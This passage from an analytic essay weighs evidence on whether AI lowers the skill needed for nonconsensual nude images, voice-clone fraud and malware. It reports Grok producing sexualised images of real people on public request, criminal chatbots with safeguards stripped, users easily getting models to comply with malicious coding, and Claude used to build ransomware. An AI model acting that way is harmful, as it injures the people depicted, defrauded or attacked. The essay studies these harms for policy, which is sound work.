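DeepNude's anonymous creator had done the skilled work in advance. According to a news story reprinted as *The world is not yet ready for DeepNude* (2019), the creator started from an open-source algorithm from the University of California at Berkeley and trained the app on 10,000 nude images. Once trained, the app could replace the clothes of any woman in a photograph with a naked body, whereas face-swapping software had to be trained again for each new face.

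The creator withdrew the app on 27 June 2019, a day after Cole's article, saying that people were too likely to misuse it (BBC, *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*). By then it had been available for several months (Inquirer Technology, *'DeepNude' app for 'undressing' women shut down after flak*, 2019). The creator expected copies to keep circulating.

DeepNude was a single-purpose program, not a foundation model, and it came out more than three years before ChatGPT. So before foundation models were in wide use, anyone with $50 and a photograph could make a nonconsensual sexual image with almost no skill.

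Similar services have multiplied since. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 tools, built on openly released models, that let people with no technical knowledge make such images within minutes. For *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025), Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues examined 20 nudify websites in July 2024. They found the sites through "top ten" articles in search results, much as a customer might, and through lists from campaign groups. One researcher went through every site page by page, and a second did the same for half of them, recording what each site offered and what it required of the user.

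Four of the 20 sites let people generate images without logging in, and six never asked users to confirm that they were adults. Nineteen specialised in undressing women. Ten said that users needed the pictured person's consent, but three of those said so only in their terms of service. Prices started at $0.06 an image and averaged $0.64, and some sites delivered images in about 15 seconds.

The websites' average price of $0.64 is less than a hundredth of the $87.50 that makers on MrDeepFakes charged. This comparison overstates the fall in price, because $87.50 bought a custom video and the websites mostly sell still images. Even so, $0.64 is much easier for a teenager to afford.

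Many apps are free to try. For *There Are No Limits!* (2025), Williams, a doctoral researcher at Columbia Journalism School, started with 101 candidate apps and kept 29 after removing, among others, dead apps, duplicates and those that weren't mainly for making nonconsensual images. *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps* (Bernard, 2025) reports that 26 of the 29 had a free trial or free tier, and about two thirds rewarded users for recruiting others. All 29 could make sexual images of women, but only 12 could make them of men. Williams also excluded apps that didn't require users or subjects to be adults, for legal and ethical reasons, so the sample probably misses some of the least restrictive ones.

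Gibson and colleagues recorded the features that each website advertised but didn't test them, because they thought it would be unethical to upload anybody's photograph. Some of the features may not work as advertised. Reports from schools are better evidence that novices succeed, because few of the students involved are likely to have trained a model. Nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported incidents since 2023 in which students used nudify tools to make sexual images of classmates, according to *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026).

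### What the builder still has to do

Foundation models have changed the work of building and running these services more than the work of using them. An owner may not need to handle a model at all. Five of the 20 websites offered their highest-paying customers an API, and Gibson and colleagues found that several sellers let buyers use the API to launch their own nudify sites, with their own branding and prices. Such an owner needs to know how to run a website and attract customers. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on a general freelancing site, and some of those freelancers would also train a sexually explicit model to order.

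Other people build add-on models without pay and give them away. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site that hosts image models, by the end of 2024. These models had been downloaded 14.9 million times. The researchers then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models from two popular families on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that 2,083 were for depicting identifiable people, and 96 per cent of those people were women.

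This figure counts models that depict real people, not sexual images. Only 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models also carried the tag "sexy", and 0.2 per cent the tag "nude". Civitai bans sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags, so the share meant for sexual use is probably higher. The researchers generated no images. Someone who downloads a model may never use it, or may make thousands of pictures with it.

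*Deepfakes on Demand* is also the source of the often-repeated claim that making an add-on model takes 20 images of the target, 24 GB of graphics memory and 15 minutes. These figures apply to building an add-on model, not to using one. They come from model descriptions and online tutorials, and the 15 minutes is what one YouTube video advertised. That presumably excludes the time spent choosing pictures, learning the software and starting again after a failure. The hardware may also be less accessible than the term "consumer-grade" suggests, since Cui and colleagues describe 24 GB of graphics memory as out of reach for many users.

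Even if training a model really takes several hours, that work serves many people. The average "Celebrity" model had about 430 downloads, so 15 minutes of training comes to roughly two seconds per download. Users had tipped the makers about $1,500 in total, or 4 cents per model, so money doesn't explain why people make them. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model, while one account had shared 975.

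Uploads jumped in August 2024, when a new family of open-weight image models called Flux came out. Among the models the researchers labelled, 29 per cent of those based on Flux depicted real people, compared with 7 per cent of those based on the older Stable Diffusion family. This is the most direct sign in this history that a new foundation model made the builder's work easier, though some uploaders may only have been remaking old add-ons for the new system.

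Making these images with downloaded models still seems to take some teaching. Medeiros and colleagues analysed about 282,000 comments on the anonymous forum 4chan and 78,000 submissions on Reddit from June to November 2025. The two groups of users had little in common. The makers' favourite model came up 1,049 times on 4chan and 18 times on Reddit, where people mostly promoted finished apps. On 4chan, Medeiros and colleagues linked people who taught others to 56.3 per cent of the cases in which a newcomer became a maker. Some of those newcomers would surely have managed alone, but there would be less demand for lessons if the process were effortless.

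### From celebrities to acquaintances

Cheaper tools may also have changed who is targeted. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 fake sexual images and videos from one section of 4chan between 27 January and 8 March 2026. Of these, 55.78 per cent targeted people outside public life, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier research.

Cui and colleagues attribute the change partly to how many photographs a maker needs. Older tools could need twenty good pictures of a person, which are easy to find for a film star but may not be for a colleague. Newer tools need only one. The data fit this explanation fairly well. Of the shared sexual add-on models for specific people, 98.6 per cent depicted female celebrities. People outside public life appeared in 60 per cent of videos, which makers can generate from a single photograph, compared with 53 per cent of still images.

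The comparison with earlier research is much weaker. MrDeepFakes, which supplied much of the earlier evidence, banned targets who weren't celebrities, so their low share there partly reflects the site's rules. The fakes of girlfriends on Reddit show that some makers wanted private targets from the beginning. The new figure also contains some error, because the software that separated celebrities from everyone else was right on 88 of 100 test images. The study therefore can't show that the share rose from 4.7 to 55.78 per cent, but it does show that most victims are ordinary people when a forum puts no limit on targets, and it gives a plausible reason why cheaper tools would expose more of them.

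The same study contains evidence that some barrier remains. Over those 41 days, people posted 16,876 requests for someone else to make a fake, and Cui and colleagues could match only 22.6 per cent of them to a result. (The true rate is probably higher, since they matched faces automatically and would have missed unclear ones.) If a website will make a fake for 6 cents, it is odd that thousands of people asked strangers for one, mostly without success.

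Some may have wanted to avoid paying or leaving a payment record, and some wanted video, which costs more and needs better hardware. Others may have wanted an audience. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that a common motive was to humiliate the target in public. A small group with skill and equipment still made much of the material. Sixty-one regular posters who used a name supplied a fifth of all the images and videos.

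### Grok

In the third stage, abusers used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, without anyone having to build an app for the purpose. Anyone can address Grok publicly through its account on X. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that an abuser previously had to find a tool, give it a picture of the target, generate the fake in private and then publish it somewhere. On X, an abuser could do all four with one public reply to a woman's own post.

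The Independent dates Grok's image-editing feature to 29 December 2025. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

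The best-known estimate of the harm comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced in 11 days, and an AI tool classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. Scaling up gives:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

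The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

The sample was large enough that chance could move the 3 million by only about 30,000 in either direction, and the 23,000 by about 4,500. The estimates depend far more on CCDH's definition, which included any realistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. CCDH also didn't look at the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who don't exist.

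CCDH also did not assess consent, so nobody knows how many of the estimated 3 million sexualised images were nonconsensual. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported that adult content creators were asking Grok to undress their own pictures to attract attention.

Other researchers used different definitions and got different shares. Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women and arrived at 1.8 million, which they called conservative. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) looked for people in minimal clothing. Fontana and colleagues counted only cases in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok produced one. They collected their data after X had restricted the feature.

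| Source | Examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 images | Sexual content or revealing clothing, any person | 65% |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations | A request to sexualise a real person, with which Grok complied | 3% |

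X imposed the restrictions in two steps. On 8 or 9 January 2026 (reports differ), it let only paying users generate images through Grok's account, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, while several governments were investigating, it announced that the account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. Neither step covered Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

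The table's figures of 65 per cent and 3 per cent rest on definitions too different to show a fall. Fontana and colleagues had no comparable data from before the restrictions, and they say they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell. They do show that it continued, with 1,526 confirmed cases between 19 February and 27 March. In 57 of these the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and leaving them out lowers the rate only from 3.05 to 2.94 per cent. Just 170 repeat users accounted for 56 per cent of the cases, and nine of them for a fifth.

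About 23 per cent of the targets were private individuals, though the model that classified them was right only about half the time. This measurement is too rough to show whether Grok attracted more abuse of public figures than 4chan did.

Nudify websites that required no skill had been around for years before the surge in January, so lack of skill can't have been what had kept most of these users from making such images. More likely they had never looked for a nudify site, or didn't want to pay for one or be seen using one. Grok was free, was on a network they already used, and gave them an audience. Musk's post came only two days after the new feature, so we can't separate the effect of convenience from the effect of publicity.

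### Could photo editing already do this?

DeepNude's creator argued that people could get the same results with any number of photo-editing programs. This is true, and it means that AI adds little risk from some abusers. Someone who was good with Photoshop and wanted to harass one woman could do so long before 2017, and AI saves that person an evening of work.

The argument also partly applies to people who aren't good at editing. Even a crude, unconvincing fake can humiliate somebody when it is passed around a school. Nobody counted fakes made by hand, so there is no baseline for measuring how many AI has added.

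It doesn't account for volume, though. Even at ten minutes per picture, a generous estimate of an editor's speed, the 1.8 million images that Conger and colleagues attribute to Grok would have taken 300,000 hours, or about 150 years of full-time work. Grok made them in nine days. Many were bikini pictures that a competent editor would have found easy to make, but most people aren't competent editors and wouldn't have spent ten minutes on a picture of a stranger.

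On the original dispute, the evidence strongly favours those who say the user needs no skill. But DeepNude had already removed most of the need for skill without a foundation model. Foundation models made the images cheaper and more varied, extended them to video, and let hobbyists do work that used to take a specialist. With Grok, they also put the ability to make such images into a product people were already using.

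None of this necessarily applies to fraud or hacking, because a fake nude harms the victim as soon as other people see it, even if the victim never believes it, responds to it or sends money.

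## Cloned voices and fraud: whether a convincing fake was the hard part

There is good evidence that copying a voice has become easy, but much less is known about how many extra frauds succeed because of it.

### From hours of speech to seconds

Older speech synthesisers generally learned one voice at a time. Someone had to collect hours of clean recordings of the speaker, match them to a transcript and train a model on them. This took specialist knowledge and usually the speaker's cooperation. A fraudster would rarely have had that much audio of a company director, let alone of somebody's teenage son.

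Developers of newer systems have already pre-trained a model on speech from many people. The user supplies only a short sample of one person's voice and some text, and the model reads the text in a similar voice. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, by Müller and Choong (2026), describes how the field moved from older designs to systems that include language models trained on small units of sound instead of words.

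Published figures vary for how much recorded speech is used to clone a voice. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) says only that the sample can be short, while a researcher on the podcast Across Acoustics puts it at three to ten seconds. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) used about four minutes per person. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because a few seconds may be enough for a recognisable copy and a few minutes for a better one. Lavan said in Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* that the work took "minimal expertise" and "almost no money". But her team listened for faulty clips and generated them again, so someone still had to notice when the result was bad.

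Cloning a voice is also cheap. In January 2024, automated phone calls in President Biden's voice told an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that the political consultant behind the calls paid $150 for the audio to a magician, who used a service that cost as little as $5 a month. The consultant also needed a telecommunications company to deliver the calls. Regulators later fined the consultant $6 million and the company $1 million.

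In early 2025, Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, examined the safeguards at six voice-cloning companies. It concluded in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of them failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The testers used existing audio of a staff member, and these four asked them only to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). The other two did somewhat more, though NBC Miami reported that users could easily get round the safeguards at five of the six.

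This was a small test, and the companies may have changed their checks since. It also covered only companies' own services, not downloaded models.

### Whether listeners can tell

Barrington and colleagues tested whether voice clones sound like the people they copy and whether they sound human at all. They cloned the voices of 220 people, using recordings of just two prompts from each. In the identity test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices were artificial. The typical listener judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person 83 per cent of the time. The figure for two different people with similar voices was only 11 per cent, so listeners weren't simply answering "same" to everything.

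In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) ran a much larger identity test, with 1,290 listeners and 100 public figures. Listeners accepted a clone as the same person in 59 per cent of responses, but they accepted a second real recording of that person in only 69 per cent. The recordings came from interviews and podcasts, where a person's voice can vary a lot, while the people in the other study all recorded themselves through one web application. Clones did worse than real recordings in both studies, but strangers often failed to recognise the real person too.

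Listeners catch more fake voices when they know that some are fake. In their second test, Barrington and colleagues asked 300 people whether single clips were real or AI-generated, and the listeners identified 61 per cent of the clones. But in three experiments with 50 listeners each, Lavan and colleagues found that people labelled clones as human about as often as real voices, though they could usually pick out generic AI voices, which don't copy anyone.

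Müller and Choong had 1,768 people play an online game with speech from 138 systems, some of which were not cloning tools. The table shows these results on a common scale, as the share of responses in which listeners accepted a voice.

| Experiment | Listeners | What they accepted | Artificial voice | Real voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 304 | Same person as in a real clip | 83% (median) | 100% (median) |
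| Tang and Groh | 1,290 | Same person as in a real clip | 59% | 69% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | A real human voice | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | A real human voice | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices added | 50 | A real human voice | 70% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | A real human voice | 29% | 64% |

Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from all their clips, which probably made the real voices sound less natural. Müller and Choong's average, on the other hand, includes old systems that are easy to spot. Players caught only 61 per cent of the fakes from commercial services, the ones a fraudster could most easily use.

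Müller and Choong also repeated a 2021 study. Listeners' accuracy on fakes hardly changed, from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent, but their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. They conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recordings. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech. Some of the real clips came from collections that didn't exist in 2021, so the change in material may explain part of the fall. If people are more suspicious, fewer may fall for a fake emergency, but more may hang up on a relative in a real one.

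A bigger weakness of the experiments as evidence about fraud is that the listeners mostly didn't know the speakers, while a parent who gets a call from a "son" knows the son's voice well. In Tang and Groh's test, listeners failed to name the speaker in 78 per cent of trials, even though all the speakers were famous. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* did compare 47 friends with 47 strangers. Strangers tended to rate clones as more trustworthy than real recordings, while friends rated them equally or less trustworthy. This suggests that people who know a voice notice something wrong with the copy, but the study didn't test whether they would be fooled.

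The experiments also don't reproduce a victim's situation. *Can You Tell It's AI?*, by Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), came closest by using scam scripts, and its listeners were right only 37.5 per cent of the time. But it had only 22 listeners and 16 clips, and the AI voices were generic. A frightened parent on a bad phone line may do worse than any of these listeners, because nobody has asked the parent whether the voice is real. However, the parent can ask a question that only their real child could answer.

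### Three frauds

One of the earliest known cases took place in March 2019. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the chief executive of a British energy firm got a call from someone who sounded like the head of its German parent company. The caller asked the executive to send €220,000 ($243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. The executive was promised that the parent company would pay the money back and sent it, and the criminals then moved it to another account (Trend Micro's *Unusual CEO Fraud via Deepfake Audio Steals US$243,000 From UK Company*). Later that day, a caller with the same voice asked for a second payment. The executive refused because the promised refund had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number.

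The voice, with its slight German accent, seems to have helped the criminals get the first payment, but an equally good voice didn't get them the second once the story stopped making sense. Infosecurity Magazine's *Deepfake Audio is the Next Social Engineering Tool* points out that pressing for payment within the hour was a familiar method and that the criminals added the voice to it. The account comes from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, and it's hard to rule out that a good human mimic made the call.

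Müller and Choong also cite a $25 million video-call fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024. CNN later identified the victim as Arup, a British engineering firm. According to Hong Kong police, a finance worker received a message about a secret transaction and suspected a scam, but stopped doubting and paid after joining a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Of the three cases, this one gives the strongest evidence that AI mattered, because the message had apparently failed to convince the worker before the fake meeting did. The criminals still had to know who worked with whom, prepare a plausible reason for secrecy, and have accounts ready to receive the money.

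Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, was the target of the family version of this fraud and described it to a Senate panel in 2023. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) recounts how a caller posing as Schildhorn's son said in tears that he was in jail after a car accident with a pregnant woman. A man claiming to be the son's lawyer then told Schildhorn to wire money, but the real son called before he sent any. The cloned voice played only a small part, and the fake lawyer handled the request for money. The scheme failed because the real son's call happened to come in time, not because the voice was unconvincing.

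Many of the older adults interviewed for *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) said they would check a suspicious story by calling a relative, and many had agreed on a family code word. Either check can defeat a perfect voice clone, provided the victim becomes suspicious and, in the case of a call, the relative answers.

### Why a clone may not suit every scam

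Criminals impersonated bosses and grandchildren long before voice cloning. A caller can sob "Grandma, it's me" and wait for the victim to supply a name, without having a recording of anyone. Using a cloned voice takes more preparation, because the criminal needs a recording of a particular person and the phone number of someone who knows that person's voice.

As an invented example, suppose a gang makes 1,000 untargeted calls of three minutes each, which takes 50 hours, and five people pay. If finding a recording, identifying the right relative and making a clone bring the total to 30 minutes per victim, the gang can make only 100 calls in the same time. The clone would then have to raise the share of calls that succeed tenfold, from 0.5 to 5 per cent, for the gang to get the same five payments.

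Weeks of research would still be worthwhile for a single payment of $25 million. So cheap cloning should matter most in frauds against companies and wealthy individuals, unless AI also makes the research and the calls much cheaper. Bhatti and colleagues describe ViKing, an experimental system that holds whole phone conversations by itself and got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates. A system like that replaces the caller's labour, which may save fraudsters more than a better voice would.

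### The FBI's figures for 2025

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, counted AI-related complaints for the first time. It recorded 22,364, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

Most of this money has little to do with calls from a familiar voice. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, and the FBI describes criminals using AI in these schemes to hold thousands of different conversations and to fake celebrity endorsements. Business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into sending a payment, accounted for $30 million, some of it involving cloned voices and some only AI-written emails. Family-distress calls accounted for just over $5 million, and the wording leaves it unclear whether this includes calls made without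 AI.

The FBI's tables also allow a comparison with complaints that don't mention AI. The averages below come from dividing losses by complaints.

| Type of fraud | Total losses | Share mentioning AI | Average loss, AI mentioned | Average loss, other complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | 7.3% | $145,000 | $117,000 |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | 1.0% | $224,000 | $122,000 |
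| Fake technical support | $2.1 billion | 0.9% | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance and family emergencies | $929 million | 2.0% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | 0.9% | $27,000 | $25,000 |

Of the categories in these figures, government impersonation is the closest to an impostor scam run by ordinary human callers. Victims lost $791 million in complaints that didn't mention AI and $7 million in those that did, and the average loss was similar in both groups. Impostors therefore took large sums without their victims noticing any AI.

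The much larger average loss for business email fraud fits the idea that fakes help most with big, targeted payments. But that average comes from only 135 complaints, so a few very large losses could have produced it. Criminals may also save their best fakes for rich targets, in which case the losses would have been large even without the fakes.

The FBI's breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete. Its rows add up to only about 13,500 AI-related complaints and $799 million, although the report says every complaint has exactly one type. The missing complaints could change the averages somewhat.

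### Too low or too high?

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) treats the $893 million as a minimum. Victims can report the use of AI only if they suspect it, and a good clone doesn't make them suspicious. The FBI likewise thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved.

The figure could also be too high as a measure of what AI caused. The FBI applies the label "AI Related" to any complaint that contains a reference to artificial intelligence. A victim may have wrongly guessed that a caller used a clone, or lost money to a scheme that merely claimed to trade with AI. Even when criminals did use AI, they might have stolen just as much without it. If a gang writes its messages with a chatbot instead of a hired worker, for example, the whole loss still counts toward the AI total.

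Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. The FBI says criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run much of it using the forced labour of trafficked people. These organisations already had plenty of people to write messages and make calls, so AI may have saved them labour without bringing in many more victims.

Losses from family-distress calls would have to be extremely undercounted to be a large part of reported fraud. Even if the true losses were ten times the $5 million, they would be about a quarter of one per cent of the $20.9 billion. These figures don't measure the distress of people who get such a call, including those like Schildhorn, who lost no money.

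Campaigners for stricter rules tend to emphasize total losses. In a 2026 complaint about a voice-cloning company, the Consumer Federation of America argues that voice cloning and similar technology have "drastically lowered the barriers" for criminals, and cites $3.5 billion in reported losses to impostor scams. The claim about barriers is right if it refers to making a fake voice. But the $3.5 billion covers impostor scams of every kind, so it doesn't measure how much cloning added.

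### Two readings, and how to choose between them

One view is that making a convincing fake was never the hard part of most fraud. Human impostors already took billions with a script, a list of phone numbers and somewhere to send the money, and AI has mostly changed how they do parts of the work. The other view is that fakes let fraudsters deceive people whom ordinary scripts couldn't, such as the finance worker in Hong Kong, and that official figures miss most of these cases because good fakes leave no trace.

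The evidence so far fits the first reading better for mass fraud, where complaints that mention AI account for a small share of losses. The second reading is more plausible for large payments that depend on recognising a particular person, but the evidence for it is a few well-known cases and one average from 135 complaints. The FBI has only one year of data so far, which is too little to show a trend.

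It would help a little if the FBI's complaint form had victims report whether they knew the person being impersonated, whether they heard that person's voice, and how they found out that AI was involved. If losses rose among people who heard a familiar voice but not in otherwise similar frauds, that would suggest that cloned voices were adding victims.

The criminals' own records are probably the most useful. When police raid a scam call centre, they may learn how many people it called, how many paid and when it began using cloned voices. A jump in payments per call after that date would support the second reading, especially if centres without clones saw no jump. If the payment rate stayed the same while the centre employed fewer callers, AI would mainly have cut its costs. Fraud could still rise if the centre spent the savings on more calls, so investigators would need the total number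 of victims as well as the rate.

An experiment could test how much the voice itself matters. Researchers could recruit pairs of relatives who agree to receive unexpected test calls at some point over several months. Each person would hear a clone of the relative, an unfamiliar human actor or the real relative make the same harmless request, and the researchers would record whether the person complied, asked a question or called back to check. The trial would miss the panic that these frauds rely on, because staging a fake car accident would be wrong even with consent. But it would test people on voices they know, which most of the listening experiments haven't done.

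## Malware made with AI: what people with little skill have managed to build

Malware can fail in more ways than a fake nude or a cloned voice. It has to run on computers its maker has never seen, evade security software, and keep evading it after defenders have learned to recognise the malware.

People who argue about whether novices can now "make malware" often have different results in mind. A program can run on its maker's laptop without ever reaching a victim, reach many victims but be stopped by their security software, or do real damage without earning any money. Most of the evidence from the field covers only one of these stages.

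### The criminal chatbots

From 2023, sellers on criminal forums advertised chatbots, WormGPT being one of the best known, that would supposedly help with anything illegal. They said they had removed a language model's safeguards and often claimed to have retrained it on hacking material.

Hughes and colleagues studied the reaction to these chatbots in a large archive of forum posts. Many members asked for free access, and some discussed the future of AI-driven crime at length, but hardly anyone discussed whether the chatbots were useful. Some users posted conversations to show that a chatbot would discuss crime, though its answers were mostly very general. Those who wanted code complained that they got nothing usable without a lot of expert help. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded in using these products to learn hacking or build anything that worked.

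One much-publicised chatbot soon left the market. People claiming to be its developers complained about the press coverage and admitted that it was only an unrestricted version of ChatGPT. They said it ran on GPT-J 6B, a free model far smaller than GPT-3, and that anyone could get the same results without them.

The services were also less varied than the number of adverts suggested. Hughes and colleagues describe research from 2023 in which Lin, Cui and colleagues traced 212 of them to eight underlying services. Lin and colleagues did get basic attack code and phishing emails from some of the services, but they were security researchers, who could tell good output from bad.

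Discussion of criminal chatbots declined from early 2024, as forum members turned to bypassing the restrictions on mainstream models. Even at its peaks, WormGPT was the subject of fewer than 25 threads at a time. In a separate study of 160 forum threads, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette also found very little successful use of custom-made criminal chatbots.

The sceptics were right about these products, but a small, repackaged model from the early 2020s is a poor guide to what a novice can do with the coding agents of 2026.

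### Ransomware from a seller who couldn't write it

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report: August 2025* described a seller based in Britain who used the company's ordinary Claude model to develop several versions of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller offered them to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that this person depended on Claude and apparently couldn't write or fix the main parts of the software alone. It banned the account.

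This case comes closest to supporting the claim that AI can let a novice build malware. Anthropic could see what the seller asked for, which is much better evidence of the seller's ability than the finished malware. Its judgment of that ability is still one company's interpretation of one customer's conversations. The advertised price also doesn't show that anyone bought the ransomware or used it successfully.

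The seller already knew how to package a criminal product, price it and advertise it to the right people, and sceptics consider business skills like these more important than programming. The seller's ransomware added to the harm only if it was cheaper or better than the ransomware already for rent, or reached new customers.

### What forum members said about AI coding

To find out how common such successes were, Hughes and colleagues searched for AI-related terms in an archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels, collected over more than 15 years. They kept the 97,895 matching threads started between 1 November 2022 (ChatGPT came out that month) and 10 December 2025.

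The researchers chose 3,203 threads to read closely. Of these, 300 came from random samples and another 300 from samples spread across the topics that software had identified. An open-weight language model had picked out the other 2,603 as being about vibe coding or its use in hacking. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The skilled members who benefited most split a job into ordinary steps and used AI for each one, often for legitimate work or hobbies. In criminal projects, too, AI mostly replaced looking up error messages and copying code from websites. Several members warned that someone who didn't understand the code wouldn't know which part had broken and would struggle even to ask the chatbot to fix it.

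The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new security flaw or meaningfully improve malware. Members often mocked those who showed off their attempts. After one person explained how to disguise a known type of malware with a chatbot's help, another replied that a security analyst facing this kind of work could finish the day's job in an hour.

The language model that sorted the study's threads labelled 106 of them, about one in a thousand, as describing how AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. When the researchers read the threads, they found that these detailed labels were almost always wrong and didn't use them, so the count doesn't measure the skill barrier. Their conclusion about novices comes from reading and judgement, and nobody knows what share of novices failed.

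It also relies partly on the lack of forum discussion about malware made with AI. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had made beginners into capable hackers, the forums would be full of guides, adverts and boasts, because earlier innovations spread that way. They did find such posts about tasks where AI had clearly been useful, such as filling websites with cheap articles, which makes the lack of posts about malware harder to dismiss.

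Someone with a profitable method has a good reason not to share it. Open forums also reveal little about private groups, and even a public advert may not mention AI. Customers of the ransomware seller Anthropic described, for example, had no particular need to know that a chatbot had written the ransomware.

### When the novices started trying

When Hughes and colleagues extended the data to 10 July 2026, the total rose to 175,290 threads, and they read another sample of 575.

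If the new threads were gathered in the same way as the old ones, AI-related discussion grew from about 2,600 threads a month to about 11,000. The underground adopted vibe coding en masse in 2026, mainly using Claude. Newcomers complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and there were many more complaints about AI-written projects that had become too tangled to maintain.

The researchers kept their view, saying they are confident that there was no evidence up to mid-2026 that AI had caused a major disruption of the hacking side of cybercrime, though they accept that some individuals may have found real technical uses for it. This result is arguably more informative than the first one, because until 2025 novices might have failed to benefit simply because few of them had seriously tried the tools. Plenty had tried them by 2026, and success still seemed to depend on expertise.

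The later sample is also weaker because it is much smaller and a language model selected 548 of its 575 threads. In the first part of the study, the researchers had warned that threads chosen this way gave a thoroughly misleading picture of the forums when taken alone, because they were mostly long discussions of vibe coding. That is less of a problem here, since novices would describe their attempts in those discussions. But a sample chosen this way could easily miss a novice who built something, sold it and never talked about how.

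### What criminals asked the models to do

Coding assistants leave logs on the user's computer that record what the user actually asked for, rather than what they are willing to say in a public forum post. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes what researchers at Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, found in logs they collected from the machines of people they regarded as malicious.

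The logs showed three main uses:

- writing malicious software
- running criminal campaigns on a larger scale
- searching for security flaws, including flaws that the finder could report to a company for a reward

People in the last group may not have been criminals, so the collection covers a broader set of people than its subject suggests.

Within each group, the results depended heavily on what the person already knew. Advanced users pushed the models further and got complex, sophisticated software. Unsophisticated users built malicious projects that technically worked but could do only a few things, and these users had little ability to improve or update them.

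So novices did build tools that ran, though Hughes and colleagues found no examples of this on the forums. The two results are compatible if novices' tools tend to run but work poorly. Being unable to update malware is a serious weakness once security companies recognise the malware, but a bad tool could still be enough for someone who wants to attack one poorly protected computer once. The sources disagree more sharply about safeguards. Biasini found that most people could get the models to comply without much effort, while forum members were complaining about how hard this had become.

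The logs don't quite show that AI helps skilled people most. To find out who benefited more, researchers would need to know what the same people could make before they had AI. Suppose, for illustration, that AI doubles what everybody can do. An expert goes from 10 units of useful work to 20, and a novice from 1 to 2. Both gained by the same factor, but the expert still produces ten times as much, so prior skill still explains nearly all the difference between their results.

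The logs also come only from people who failed to protect them. Biasini acknowledges this, noting that criminals make mistakes and chatbots leave traces. More careful criminals are probably underrepresented, and if they are also more skilled, the average person in the logs is less skilled than the average criminal using AI.

### Twelve samples out of 405

Security companies can see which malware reaches the computers they protect. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples of malware linked to AI. The samples came from published research, a public collection where people upload suspicious files, and the company's own analysis system. Only 12 of them, or 3 per cent, had appeared on customers' machines.

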